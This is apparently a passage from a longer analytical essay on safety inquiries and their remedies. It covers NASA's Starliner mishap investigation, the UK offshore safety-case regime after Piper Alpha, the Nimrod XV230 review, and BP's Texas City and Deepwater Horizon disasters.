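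Those auditors work for the agency's inspector general, whose office is outside the chain of command that ran the flight. NASA OIG's *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, published in June 2026, traces the overconfidence to Boeing's long record in space and its use of components that had flown before. NASA had accepted launch schedules that the auditors considered unrealistic. It also did not use its limited contractual right to see Boeing's flight-simulator training data, so it never fully analysed the failures in those simulations. This complicates the finding about hands-off contracts, because the contract was not the only reason NASA saw too little.

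### "Pushing a rock uphill"

While Wilmore and Williams waited on the station, engineers and managers argued about whether Starliner could bring them home. *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, by the management scholar Roberto (2026), quotes the team's report at length on this dispute. Leaders at Boeing and in the Commercial Crew Program kept signalling that they were ready to undock, which many colleagues thought premature. Staff from the station programme and flight operations felt ignored, as did the technical authorities, engineers whose independent role NASA had created after losing the Shuttle Columbia and its crew in 2003. Some people stopped objecting, and one witness recalled colleagues saying "Why bother?" of a manager who seemed to have made up his mind.

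Some interviewees thought the managers' Shuttle experience had shaped their judgement. The crew of a damaged Shuttle usually had nowhere to wait and no other vehicle to bring them back, so accepting the risk of return was often the only option. Starliner's crew, however, could stay on the space station until another company's capsule fetched them.

The mission management team published no agendas for its meetings, so people attended every one in case it decided how the crew would return. Technical staff said they had too little time between meetings to evaluate data. Several witnesses brought up unprofessional conduct before interviewers asked about it, which makes their accounts more persuasive. They described yelling, and one called it "probably the ugliest environment that I've been in".

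Some participants also felt that NASA had to show that Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. Robert Lund had said that the burden of proof was reversed in the same way at Thiokol on the night before Challenger's launch. This time, the people with doubts prevailed. Senior officials outside the programme stepped in to ensure more analysis before the final decision, and discussions improved after Boeing replaced some key team members.

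Inquiries into fatal accidents seldom examine a decision in which the doubters won. The Starliner team did, and it found the same pressure, impatience and ignored engineers that those inquiries find, even though NASA took the cautious option. These pressures therefore did not determine the outcome, and the differences between Starliner and Challenger deserve as much attention as the similarities. Thiokol's engineers had one evening, and their only alternative to launching Challenger was a delay that their customer did not want, whereas Starliner's engineers had three months, ground tests and a Dragon capsule that could bring the crew home.

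After a near miss, witnesses can also describe a bad meeting without implying that it killed somebody. Hindsight still affects them, but it can favour either side. The thruster failure during the descent made the doubters look right, although it was a separate fault from the ones they had been arguing about. A defender of the managers could reply that the capsule landed safely, so the astronauts would probably have survived on board, but one landing cannot show how large the risk was.

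The managers have other points in their favour. The investigators accepted that crew safety was the main subject of discussion throughout the mission. Much of their criticism concerns how leaders came across, in phrases such as "perceived as" and "gave the impression". People outside the Commercial Crew Program felt excluded from the decisions, but people inside it told the investigators that they were overwhelmed by outside input. Both complaints are plausible when nobody is sure who decides, and the investigators found that the crew programme, the station programme and Boeing had overlapping authority.

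### Why nobody called it a mishap

Type A is NASA's most serious grade of accident. An event qualifies if mission failure and property damage cost $2 million or more in total, if a crewed craft is a total loss, or if a craft unexpectedly departs from controlled flight, with some exceptions. The grade covers a wide range of events, including the loss of both Shuttles and the recent wheels-up landing of a NASA research aircraft, in which nobody was hurt.

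Starliner had lost control near the station, and Isaacman put the costs at about $200 million, a hundred times the threshold. Yet NASA did not classify the flight as a mishap for 21 months. Isaacman said that concern for the programme's reputation had influenced the choice, while the inspector general blamed ambiguities in NASA's reporting rules. These explanations could both be true, because unclear rules let people choose the less embarrassing reading. But NASA had labelled the uncrewed test of December 2019 a close call in less than three months, which suggests that the wording of the rules was not the only problem.

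A Type A mishap requires an independent investigation, so declaring one in June 2024 would have prevented the programme from investigating itself. The declaration also puts the event in NASA's mishap database, where engineers on other projects can find it. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA and Congress, argued that a prompt declaration after docking would have made it much clearer who had the authority to decide how the crew came home. If he is right, some of the shouting happened because NASA had not declared a mishap.

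The investigators recommended the Type A classification, and Isaacman adopted it when he released their report. He said the classification reflected the cost and what could have happened if Starliner had failed to dock, and that he was not comparing the flight with the loss of the Shuttles.

### What changed in 2026

The team made 61 recommendations. Some concern hardware, such as the thrusters, the helium seals and the lack of adequate backup for the engine burn that brings the capsule out of orbit. Others concern testing, including qualification tests closer to flight conditions and more frequent telemetry readings. The rest concern organisation and culture. Isaacman promised that no crew would fly on Starliner until engineers had understood and corrected the technical causes, the propulsion system was fully qualified, and NASA had carried out the "appropriate" recommendations, a condition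 that leaves NASA to decide which recommendations to carry out.

Boeing did not dispute the findings. It thanked NASA for a thorough investigation and said it had made substantial progress on technical fixes and "driven significant cultural changes across the team", but it did not respond to the criticism of its leaders. Boeing had been much more confident during the flight. *NASA chief classifies Starliner flight as "Type A" mishap* reports that Mark Nappi, who ran Boeing's side of the programme, called the day of the docking "outstanding", and that in August 2024 the company still expressed high confidence in bringing the crew home on Starliner.

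A week after the report came out, Isaacman replaced two senior managers. SpacePolicyOnline's *Two Top NASA Spaceflight Leaders Replaced* reports that Ken Bowersox, the head of space operations, retired and Steve Stich, who managed the Commercial Crew Program, moved to another post. Ten days before publication, and three months after the investigators had finished, Stich was still giving April as the earliest date for Starliner's next flight. NASA later reorganised its human spaceflight work and, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Announces Major Reorganization*, put Commercial Crew in a division under Dana Weigel, who had long managed the station programme. Staff in that programme were among those who had felt ignored in 2024.

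The safety panel's annual report warned that NASA's biggest problems, including its workforce, acquisition, technical authority and budgets, were connected. The inspector general likewise doubted that NASA had enough skilled people to oversee Boeing properly. *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* (Howell, 2026) reports that NASA accepted all six of the audit's recommendations. They include delaying payments to Boeing until NASA certifies Starliner, clarifying the mishap rules and giving NASA access to the companies' simulator tests.

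NASA still wants two providers after the investigation. In June the inspector general said that NASA had authorised further Boeing flights too early, and questioned $127.9 million in payments. In September NASA announced that it would take up options for a fifth and a sixth Starliner flight, as Xinhua's *NASA, Boeing outline next steps for Starliner* (2026) reports. The agency does not expect Starliner to carry astronauts again until 2028, and it plans to retire the station in 2030.

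Starliner will fly once without a crew before it carries astronauts again. *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026) gives the date of the uncrewed flight as January 2027. That flight will carry cargo and test changes meant to keep the thrusters cooler. NASA and Boeing have also decided to redesign the thruster valves, but they will finish that work only after the cargo flight. Unless NASA adds another test, the new valves will first fly with astronauts on board.

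## The safety case as remedy and as failure, from Piper Alpha to Nimrod

Thiokol's engineers in 1986, and some of the people deciding about Starliner in 2024, felt that they had to prove a spacecraft unsafe before anyone would hold it back. British law placed the burden of proving safety on offshore oil and gas operators after explosions destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in 1988 and killed 167 people. Each operator must now write a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a particular installation is acceptably safe for a particular use. It may not run the installation until a regulator accepts the case. Britain's railways and armed forces adopted safety cases too, and some researchers now propose them for AI. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod with a completed safety case caught fire in flight, and all 14 people on board died.

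### Two permits for one pump

The oil company Occidental ran Piper Alpha, a platform in the North Sea about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen. Two pumps, A and B, pushed condensate, a liquid made mostly of propane, into the platform's oil pipeline. On 6 July 1988 pump A was out of service, waiting for work on its motor drive. Fitters had removed its pressure relief valve under a separate permit and closed the open pipe with a metal plate, which nobody tested for leaks.

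A permit to work is a form showing people on a platform which equipment others are working on. It helps only if whoever is about to start a machine sees it, and Macleod and Richardson (2018), in *Piper Alpha*, explain why the night shift probably did not. Staff kept suspended permits in the safety office instead of the control room, and filed them by trade, not by location. The missing valve belonged one floor above the pump and some 15 metres away. Lead operators did not go through suspended permits at shift handover. Maintenance staff had got into the habit of signing permits and leaving them for the operators when the operators were busy.

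Pump B stopped at about 9.45 p.m. and would not restart, so the operators turned to pump A. They knew its maintenance had not yet begun, so this was reasonable. At about 10 p.m. perhaps 30 kilograms of condensate escaped past the plate and exploded. The crew usually kept the fire pumps on manual so that the intakes would not suck in divers, and smoke and flames stopped anyone from reaching the pumps to start them. Burning oil heated the gas pipelines from neighbouring platforms until they burst. Of the 226 people on board, 61 survived, and two rescuers also died.

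### From the permit to the regulator

A week later the government appointed a Scottish judge, Lord Cullen, to hold a public inquiry. Most of the wreckage lay on the seabed and none of the platform's senior managers had survived, so his account of the leak is only the most probable of several. His criticism of Occidental does not depend on that account. According to Macleod and Richardson, Cullen found that the permit procedure was inadequate, that people did not follow it, that Occidental had not trained them to use it and that nobody monitored it.

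The strongest evidence against the company predates the fire. In September 1987 a rigger died on Piper Alpha in an accident that exposed the same weaknesses in permits and handovers. A court fined Occidental, but the company still did not fix the weaknesses. Cullen's explanation, reported by Vielvoye (1990) in the Oil & Gas Journal, was that managers heard of no problems with the permits and concluded that there were none.

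Department of Energy inspectors had visited the platform in June 1987 and again in June 1988, weeks before the disaster. Cullen called their inspections "superficial to the point of being little use". The department was short of inspectors, but Cullen doubted that more would have solved the problem, because he questioned whether inspections of that type could ever assess how well a company managed safety.

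The department was also responsible for oil production, which some people saw as a conflict of interest, according to Energy Voice. But the energy secretary, John Wakeham, told MPs that independence was not Cullen's reason for moving offshore safety to another body, and that Cullen had found no evidence that the department put production before safety (Hansard, the official record of Parliament, 1990). Wakeham ran the department and so had an interest in saying this, but he published Cullen's report the same day and any MP could check it. Cullen wanted a single regulator for the new system he was proposing, and on balance he preferred the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which already regulated large industrial plants on land. In 1980 a committee considering the same question had preferred, also on balance, to leave safety with the department.

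Cullen made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them on the day of publication. HSE took over offshore safety regulation, and new safety case regulations, made in 1992, came into force in May 1993. Operators submitted 215 safety cases for existing installations and designs. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* reports that one, from Norway, was a day late.

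### What the operator has to show

A safety case describes the installation's major hazards, such as fire and explosion, and the company's system for managing them. The operator must show that it has reduced the risk to people from major accidents to the lowest level that is reasonably practicable. The case must also cover a temporary refuge where people can shelter and the means of evacuating them. The operator audits whether its staff do what the document describes, and HSE reviews those audits. The operator revises the case when circumstances change significantly.

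Under fixed rules, by contrast, the regulator prescribes a measure and inspectors check that it is there. Cullen thought many of the existing rules imposed solutions where they should have set objectives, and that companies could come to put compliance ahead of safety. Pipeline valves illustrate the two methods. Soon after the disaster, the government had ordered every operator to fit emergency shutdown valves close to the sea surface. Cullen recommended no such order for valves on the seabed. Operators would instead have to demonstrate adequate protection against a burst pipeline, whether by a seabed valve or by some other means.

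The fire pumps on Piper Alpha suggest why a safety case might work better than fixed rules. An inspector enforcing a rule that required fire pumps would have found them in place. The writer of a good safety case would have had to explain what would happen if a fire started while the pumps were on manual, and might then have learned that other platforms switched theirs to manual only when divers were near the intakes. But a safety case is harder to check than compliance with a rule, because the regulator has to judge the quality of an argument, and a company can write a persuasive one without thinking very hard.

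### Whether the North Sea became safer

In *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), HSE reported "evidence of a substantial reduction in risk" under the new system. The evidence came from risk calculations in a limited number of safety cases, which operators had submitted to win HSE's acceptance, so it is much weaker than a fall in the number of leaks or deaths would be.

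HSE also hired researchers at Aberdeen University to interview managers at 21 companies. Nine companies said that the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and ten of the other twelve named Cullen's report as the main influence, so 19 of the 21 credited either the inquiry or the resulting law. But the managers were describing their procedures and attitudes. They expected fewer accidents in the long run, but did not think anyone could separate the effect of the new systems from other causes.

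The companies had spent between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion on compliance by the end of 1995, at the low end of HSE's forecast. Many managers thought the process too bureaucratic. Some doubted the value of the numerical risk assessments, which companies often contracted out because they lacked the skills to do them.

Charles Woolfson distrusts accident records, which would be the obvious way to settle the matter. In *Safety on North Sea oil platforms is being hampered by free market philosophy*, he cites evidence that the industry was "massaging" its injury statistics to keep regulators away. Injuries are also a poor guide to the risk of explosions, and explosions on Piper Alpha's scale are rare. Even 25 years without one would be weak evidence of improvement, because if the old system would have produced one every 25 years on average, it would still have had a 37% chance of producing none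 in that time.

### Hazard H73

The Nimrod was a maritime patrol aircraft developed from the Comet airliner. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 had just refuelled in mid-air over southern Afghanistan when its crew received a fire warning from the bomb bay. Six minutes later another pilot saw the aircraft explode. An RAF board of inquiry, working without the wreckage, concluded that escaped fuel had probably touched a hot-air pipe in a compartment that the crew could not reach.

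The defence secretary then asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to find out who and what had let this happen. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009) he accepted the board's findings and traced the danger to design changes in about 1969, 1979 and 1989, the last of which added permanent in-flight refuelling equipment. He thought the fuel had most likely come from an overflow during refuelling.

His central finding concerned the aircraft's safety case, which took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. BAE Systems, the successor to the Nimrod's makers, did the first two phases. A project team at the Ministry of Defence (MOD) did the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the summary of what went wrong. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified",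 and did not tell its customer how many. QinetiQ approved the work without reading the reports. The hot pipe was listed as hazard H73, open and unclassified, until the MOD's team marked it "tolerable".

Haddon-Cave attributed all this to a general belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The Shuttle's 24 successful launches had similarly reassured NASA's managers. The Nimrod's record was even less relevant than it looked, because the refuelling equipment was only about 17 years old and the RAF had been using the fleet much more heavily since the late 1990s. Nimrods had also leaked fuel for decades, and in November 2004 a hot air duct burst on another Nimrod while the safety case was still being prepared.

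Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. His claim that it would have identified the danger is very strong, because the engineers had already given the hazard a number and only needed to assess it. To prevent the loss, the MOD would also have had to restrict or modify an aircraft it badly needed for two wars. It probably would have done so if clearly warned of a catastrophic fire, but that depends on how it was setting its priorities at the time, which Haddon-Cave investigated next.

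### Dating and measuring the cuts

In a chapter called *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, Haddon-Cave argued that airworthiness stopped being the MOD's top concern after the Strategic Defence Review of 1998, a government overhaul of the armed forces. He supported this with budget papers and testimony from the two officers who ran the ministry's logistics organisation between 1999 and 2004.

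| Pressure | Size | Period | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in the defence budget | 3% in real terms | 2000 to 2003 | The 1998 defence review |
| Assumed efficiency savings | 3% of operating costs a year | 2000 to 2004 | The 1998 defence review |
| "Strategic Goal" for logistics | 20% of output costs | 2000 to 2005/06 | The first chief of defence logistics |
| Staff reductions in logistics | 20 to 40% | From 2002 | The consultancy McKinsey, whose advice the MOD accepted |

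The MOD deducted the expected savings from each year's budget in advance, so a unit that failed to make them ran short of money. By mid-2002 the logistics organisation, which included the Nimrod team, had more than 900 cost-cutting initiatives under way. But it had achieved only 5.6% of the 20% target, so it had to save faster just as British forces prepared to invade Iraq.

General Sir Sam Cowan, the first chief of defence logistics, said that the 20% target "comes entirely from me" and could have been 15% or 25%. He had not assessed the overall risks because he expected people to assess each change separately. He also denied that the target had cut anyone's budget, which Haddon-Cave rejected as "a distinction without a difference". Cowan's successor, Air Chief Marshal Sir Malcolm Pledger, said he had "no idea" whether the target was achievable, but that an officer given a job should "salute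 smartly and get on with it".

This is much better evidence of production pressure than most inquiries obtain. It includes the amounts and dates, and the man who chose the largest target explained how he chose it. The pressure also coincided with the work on the safety case, between 2001 and 2005, but its effect on that work is less certain. The leader of the Nimrod team, George Baber, said that he had felt "abandoned" after the MOD removed a level of supervision above him. Haddon-Cave was probably right to believe that savings and reorganisation had taken up attention that Baber should have given to the safety case. But the MOD had paid for the safety case, and its budget does not explain why BAE Systems concealed the gaps or why QinetiQ did not read the reports.

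The choice of 1998 as a starting point is also a problem. In July of that year an RAF review team warned of low staffing, declining experience and a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands on the Nimrod force. Officials dismissed the report as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Haddon-Cave rightly called it prescient, and it is good evidence that the MOD was warned. But the conditions it described already existed in 1998, so the cuts of 2000 and later cannot have caused them. Haddon-Cave himself described a "bow wave" of unfunded commitments left over from the defence cuts of the 1990s.

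### Ten names

Haddon-Cave criticised ten people by name: three from BAE Systems, three from the MOD's Nimrod team, two from QinetiQ, and Cowan and Pledger. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* listed them with their alleged failings. *Nimrod Review*, an entry in an aviation encyclopedia, quotes his self-imposed test that naming a person had to be necessary, fair, proportionate and in the public interest.

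The bacteriologist Hugh Pennington approved of the review's decision to name individuals. In *Normalisation of deviance*, published in the London Review of Books, he noted that the review had no statutory powers, sat in MOD premises and borrowed some of the ministry's staff, but he took the names as proof that it was independent. They do show that Haddon-Cave was willing to embarrass the department that had appointed him, though not whether he picked the right people.

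*Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, a page on a campaigning website, argues that the ten people Haddon-Cave named had no right of reply, and that by starting his account in 1998 he blamed the officers who served afterwards and praised their predecessors, under whom the failings had begun. The first complaint is overstated for Cowan and Pledger, who both gave evidence and whose defences Haddon-Cave quoted at length. The second is more serious, given the 1998 warning and the inherited debts.

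Naming individuals is also hard to reconcile with an organisational explanation. If the job of leading the Nimrod team was as overwhelming as witnesses said, another officer might well have failed at it too. Haddon-Cave answered that the pressures went "some way to explaining (whilst not excusing)" what Baber and his colleague did. Naming has a practical advantage, because Cowan can dispute a finding that he set a target without assessing its risks, whereas nobody in particular can dispute a finding about culture. But it may make witnesses at the next inquiry less candid, because they will have read what happened to the ten people named in this one.

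### Paper safety

Haddon-Cave criticised safety cases harshly, and he applied his criticism to military equipment generally. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) lists a dozen faults. The safety cases were too long and obscure, and gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote the documents in back offices. Auditors checked whether the process had been followed and ignored the content. Hardly anyone at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods and their mechanics were based, knew that a Nimrod safety case existed.

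Cullen had heard much the same about the railways when he led the inquiry into the 1999 train collision at Ladbroke Grove in London. Witnesses complained of safety cases that consultants had written to satisfy the regulations and of audits that "tended to chase paper trails". Cullen remarked that safety cases tended to become bureaucratic. The railway companies had an outside regulator and had not been through the Strategic Defence Review, so safety cases can turn into paperwork without defence cuts and despite outside regulation.

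Safety cases fail partly because a writer whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for reasons to think so. Haddon-Cave called the results "self-fulfilling prophesies". John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety specialists at the University of York, recommended arguing instead that the risks are under control, and saying where they are not. Kelly also warned of the "apologetic safety case", which excuses a known defect because redesign would cost too much, and pointed out that organisations often have someone to write the case but nobody with the skill to challenge it. After Piper Alpha, the law moved the burden of proof onto the operator, but that burden meant little for the Nimrod because the people judging the proof already believed the aircraft was safe.

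Haddon-Cave nevertheless called safety cases "invaluable", and argued that their faults came from misuse. His own evidence partly supports him, since the method did identify hazard H73, which people then neglected. The managers in HSE's survey also supported the idea of safety cases in general, despite their complaints. But this defence can excuse any failure, because a safety case that misses the fatal hazard can always be called a bad one. A government choosing a system of regulation needs to know how it performs when busy people use it to a deadline.

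He proposed keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", making them short, and having the services write them with the crews and mechanics who use the equipment. He also wanted the regulator to own them, which would stop the MOD from outsourcing its thinking. But this departs from Cullen's division of labour, in which the operator makes the argument and a separate body decides whether to accept it, and it gives the regulator some stake in the risk case being right.

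The rest of his programme drew heavily on earlier inquiries. He acknowledged a large debt to Cullen and listed twelve parallels with the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's account of NASA before the Shuttle loss of 2003, including a "can do" attitude, staff cuts and engineering by PowerPoint. The resemblance is real, but the twelve parallels are not independent confirmations, because an investigator who has studied one disaster closely will tend to notice the same features in the next.

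The government accepted almost all of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, and the MOD set up the Military Aviation Authority to regulate the safety of military flying. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) told an oil industry conference marking 25 years since Piper Alpha that the authority was well on the way to becoming "a world-class organization". He had proposed the authority himself, and he was praising how quickly the MOD had built it. Judging whether its safety cases were any better than the Nimrod's would still require reading them.

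## BP's two disasters, Texas City in 2005 and Deepwater Horizon in 2010

The oil company BP received a long list of safety recommendations between its two disasters, so its history is an unusually direct test of whether an inquiry's reforms prevent another disaster. On 23 March 2005 an explosion at its refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. On 20 April 2010 a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people and started the largest offshore oil spill in American history.

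At Texas City, operators were restarting a unit after a month of maintenance. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower while its outlet valve stayed closed. The tower's gauge, which covered only the bottom 9 feet, showed about 8 feet of liquid and falling when the true level was 158 feet. The tower overflowed, and relief valves sent the liquid to a 1950s-design drum whose stack opened to the air. Liquid shot out of the stack and evaporated, and an idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour. The dead were all contractors working in or near temporary trailers, the closest of which was 121 feet from the drum.

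### From the budget to the control room

CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), based on 370 interviews and more than 30,000 documents, traces the accident to BP's headquarters in London. In 1999, after merging with Amoco, which had owned the Texas City refinery, BP told its businesses to cut cash costs by at least 25%. One refinery manager thought the target unsafe and refused to meet it in full. Texas City cut its costs by 23% in a year. Amoco had already been cutting costs for most of the decade, and the refinery's maintenance spending fell by 41% between 1992 and 1999. Late in 2004, headquarters asked for another 25% cut from the 2005 budget, and the refinery's manager got less than half of that cut reversed.

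These figures show pressure on costs. The CSB also had to connect that pressure to the morning of the explosion, and did so through particular decisions.

| What went wrong on 23 March | Earlier decision |
|---|---|
| One control room operator ran three units during a start-up | BP merged two operators' posts in 1999; reviews that year and in 2001 advised a second operator for start-ups |
| Operators had little practice with abnormal conditions | The refinery cut its central training staff from 28 to 8 and had no simulator for them |
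| The level gauge, the sight glass and a pressure valve did not work properly | Managers knew of the faults but restarted the unit without repairs |
| Liquid escaped through an open stack | In 2002 engineers proposed connecting the drum to a flare, which would burn off escaping gas; BP chose a cheaper option |

The blowdown stack provides the strongest link between cost-cutting and the Texas City explosion. BP kept the stack to save money although a safer design existed, and the CSB could describe how that design, if large enough, would have contained the liquid. The link through staffing is weaker. Two technicians who knew the unit were on site that day but were working elsewhere in the refinery for higher pay, and the one supervisor with the right experience had left for a family emergency. More staff would have helped, but so would assigning the existing staff differently. The 2005 budget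 cut was less than three months old, so it cannot explain the faulty gauge or the obsolete drum.

The operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row, and the CSB judged that fatigue had probably contributed. Hidden drew much the same inference about the technician at Clapham, but the Texas City operator himself reported sleeping five or six hours a night. Habit was also a factor, as operators had filled the tower beyond the range of its gauge in more than three-quarters of start-ups over the previous five years, and nobody had investigated.

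BP rejected the argument that budget cuts had caused the explosion. Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion* (2006) reports that the company's own investigation named four critical factors: the loss of containment, the start-up procedures and how skilfully staff applied them, the control of work and siting of trailers, and the design of the stack. A BP spokesman told EHS Today's *CSB* that the company's investigators had not identified budget decisions as a root cause. Yet in 2002 a study for BP had concluded that the refinery's poor condition was "clearly linked" to lower maintenance spending. BP could still argue that the cuts had worn out the refinery without causing this explosion. The cuts probably don't explain the siting of the trailers, since the siting review missed the danger.

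BP also had clear warnings before the Texas City explosion. In January 2005 consultants who had surveyed 1,080 employees reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". A refinery business plan dated 15 March, eight days before the explosion, included a warning that someone would probably be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months.

### Why good injury figures misled managers

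Oil and chemical companies distinguish two kinds of safety. Personal safety means preventing accidents that usually hurt one worker, such as falls, cuts and vehicle collisions. Process safety means keeping dangerous materials and energy inside the equipment. A leak can cause a fire or explosion that kills many people at once. A company improves personal safety with harnesses, training and seat belts, and process safety with sound pipes, working alarms and enough trained operators.

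BP mainly measured personal safety. In July 2004 Texas City's managers told a visiting executive that their injury rate was the "best ever". Three workers died there that year, but BP's calculation counted each death as one injury. Leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP tracked these figures but did not use them to manage safety. Senior executives considered intervening at Texas City but, according to the CSB, decided against it because injury rates had improved.

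The refinery's bonus scheme reinforced the habit of judging safety by injury rates. Cost counted for 50% of the bonus formula and safety for 10%, and the only safety measure in 2003 and 2004 was the injury rate. In 2003 BP had dropped the completion of process safety repairs and other follow-up work from the formula. The share of this work completed on time fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the manager responsible blamed the change in the formula. This decline is better evidence of how incentives affected conduct than most statements about culture, though other pressures also grew in those years. The federal workplace regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), had made a similar mistake by concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates.

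### The Baker panel's survey of five refineries

In August 2005, after two more serious accidents at Texas City that summer, the CSB urged BP to commission an independent review of its safety culture. BP appointed eleven people under James Baker, a former secretary of state. They included a union safety specialist, a retired refining executive and Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. The charter of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) required the panel to examine all five of BP's American refineries without assigning blame or looking for the causes of the explosion.

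BP paid for the panel, as the CSB's chairwoman acknowledged (Merritt, in *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board*). BP withheld some documents, including managers' performance contracts, and its lawyers sat in on interviews with senior managers but not with hourly workers. The panel and its staff interviewed more than 700 people.

In May 2006 the panel asked everyone at the refineries whether they agreed with 65 statements about process safety, and 7,451 of 10,298 employees and contractors (72%) replied. One statement was that management cared more about correcting the hazard than about assigning blame after an incident or near miss. The table shows the share who disagreed with this statement.

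| Refinery | Response rate | Operators who disagreed | Operations managers who disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carson, California | 67% | 16% | 5% |
| Cherry Point, Washington | 74% | 7% | 0% |
| Texas City, Texas | 76% | 46% | 17% |
| Toledo, Ohio | 71% | 50% | 5% |
| Whiting, Indiana | 65% | 25% | 7% |

Toledo's managers evidently had little idea how their operators saw them. On another question, 52% of Toledo's operators and 43% of Texas City's said they could not challenge refinery management over process safety without fearing the consequences. Contractors generally gave favourable answers, but 38% of them across the five refineries felt unable to challenge management.

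No other company's workers had taken the survey, so the panel could not say whether BP was worse than its competitors. BP's workers had not taken it before the explosion either, and the explosion might have made their answers more negative. Operators at Toledo had not lived through the disaster but were at least as critical as those at Texas City, which partly addresses that concern. But it also shows that poor survey results were not unique to the refinery that exploded.

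Engineers working for the panel also found that pressure had built up behind seven of eight safety disks on one tower at Whiting, which can stop a disk from bursting when it should. Operators had recorded the problem in their quarterly logs for two years. Cherry Point had the best survey results, but some managers there dismissed the engineers' criticism of how they scheduled valve tests. BP's own auditors had raised similar concerns in 2002.

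The panel concluded that all five refineries had serious process safety problems. It did not find enough information to say whether BP had ever intentionally withheld money from safety to cut costs. This is consistent with the CSB's finding that cuts had damaged safety, which did not require proof that anyone intended the damage.

### What BP had finished by 2009

The panel made ten recommendations:

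- leadership on process safety from the board and executives
- a single process safety management system for the refineries
- better process safety knowledge among managers, workers and contractors
- an open and trusting culture at each refinery
- clear responsibility for results
- more expert support for refinery managers
- measures that give early warning as well as counts of past failures
- stronger audits
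- monitoring by the board, with an independent monitor for at least five years
- becoming an industry leader in process safety

On the day the panel's recommendations were published, BP promised to implement them, Reliable Plant reported. It hired panel member L. Duane Wilson as the monitor. It created a company-wide operating management system, removed trailers from dangerous areas and began replacing open stacks. By 2009 it had spent more than $1 billion at Texas City.

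In 2005 OSHA fined BP $21 million under a settlement that required the company to correct hazards at the refinery. In October 2009, after finding much of this work unfinished, OSHA proposed a further $87.4 million in fines, then the largest penalty in its history. About $57 million was for 270 failures to do what the settlement required, including work on pressure relief systems, the equipment that had released the liquid in 2005. The rest was for 439 new alleged violations. BP said it had complied and that it and OSHA disagreed about what the settlement meant. In August 2010 BP agreed to pay $50.6 million for the unfinished work, and it later settled most of the other charges for $13 million.

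Some changes reached well beyond BP. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, wrote new guidance on where to put trailers after the CSB asked for it. CSB (2025), the board's review of its Texas City recommendations twenty years on, illustrates this guidance with the Husky refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, where an explosion in 2018 injured 36 people but killed nobody. A rule about how far a trailer must be from a drum is much easier to carry out and check than a recommendation to develop trust.

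### Nine decisions at the Macondo well

In April 2010 the crew of the Deepwater Horizon had finished drilling BP's Macondo well, under almost a mile of water, and were sealing it until BP was ready to produce oil. Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton had pumped the cement meant to hold back the oil and gas. To test the seal, the crew lowered the pressure in the well and checked whether it rose again. It rose repeatedly, to 1,400 pounds per square inch in the drill pipe. The crew explained this away, accepted a reading from another pipe, and went on replacing heavy drilling mud with seawater, which was too light to hold the gas down. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed, then failed to seal the well.

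President Barack Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, led by Bob Graham, a former senator, and William Reilly, a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency. Its report, *Deep Water* (2011), listed nine decisions that had increased the risk even though a safer alternative existed. Seven had saved time, and the Commission could not tell whether the other two had. For example, BP used six centralisers, devices that hold a pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement flows evenly round it, although Halliburton had calculated that 21 were needed. A team that could have checked the cement flew home without doing so. The well was nearly six weeks late and more than $58 million over budget.

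The Commission argued that these decisions showed a failure of management. Engineers and rig crews had made them one at a time, and BP had no adequate procedure for judging how much each one added to the overall risk. The Commission extended this argument to the industry. Halliburton had test results suggesting that its cement was unstable, and Transocean had not told the Deepwater Horizon's crew that it had come close to a similar blowout in the North Sea four months earlier. Both companies worked for oil producers all over the world, so the Commission concluded that the root causes were "systemic".

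The Commission's inference from these decisions to failures of management is persuasive because it does not depend on anyone having been greedy. Its chief counsel, Fred Bartlit, said he had found no case of a person consciously choosing money over safety. The list of decisions is weaker evidence about motive. A rig like this cost about $1 million a day, and nearly every extra precaution takes time, so most risky choices on any rig will also save time. To show that haste had biased BP's choices, the Commission would also have needed to count the times BP chose the slower, safer course.

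There is less evidence for the claim about the whole industry. Executives of ExxonMobil and Shell told Congress that they would not have drilled the well as BP did. They were defending their own companies, but evidence from one well cannot prove them wrong. The evidence about preparation for a spill was better, because the big companies' response plans for the Gulf were nearly identical to BP's, and several of them mentioned protecting walruses, which do not live there.

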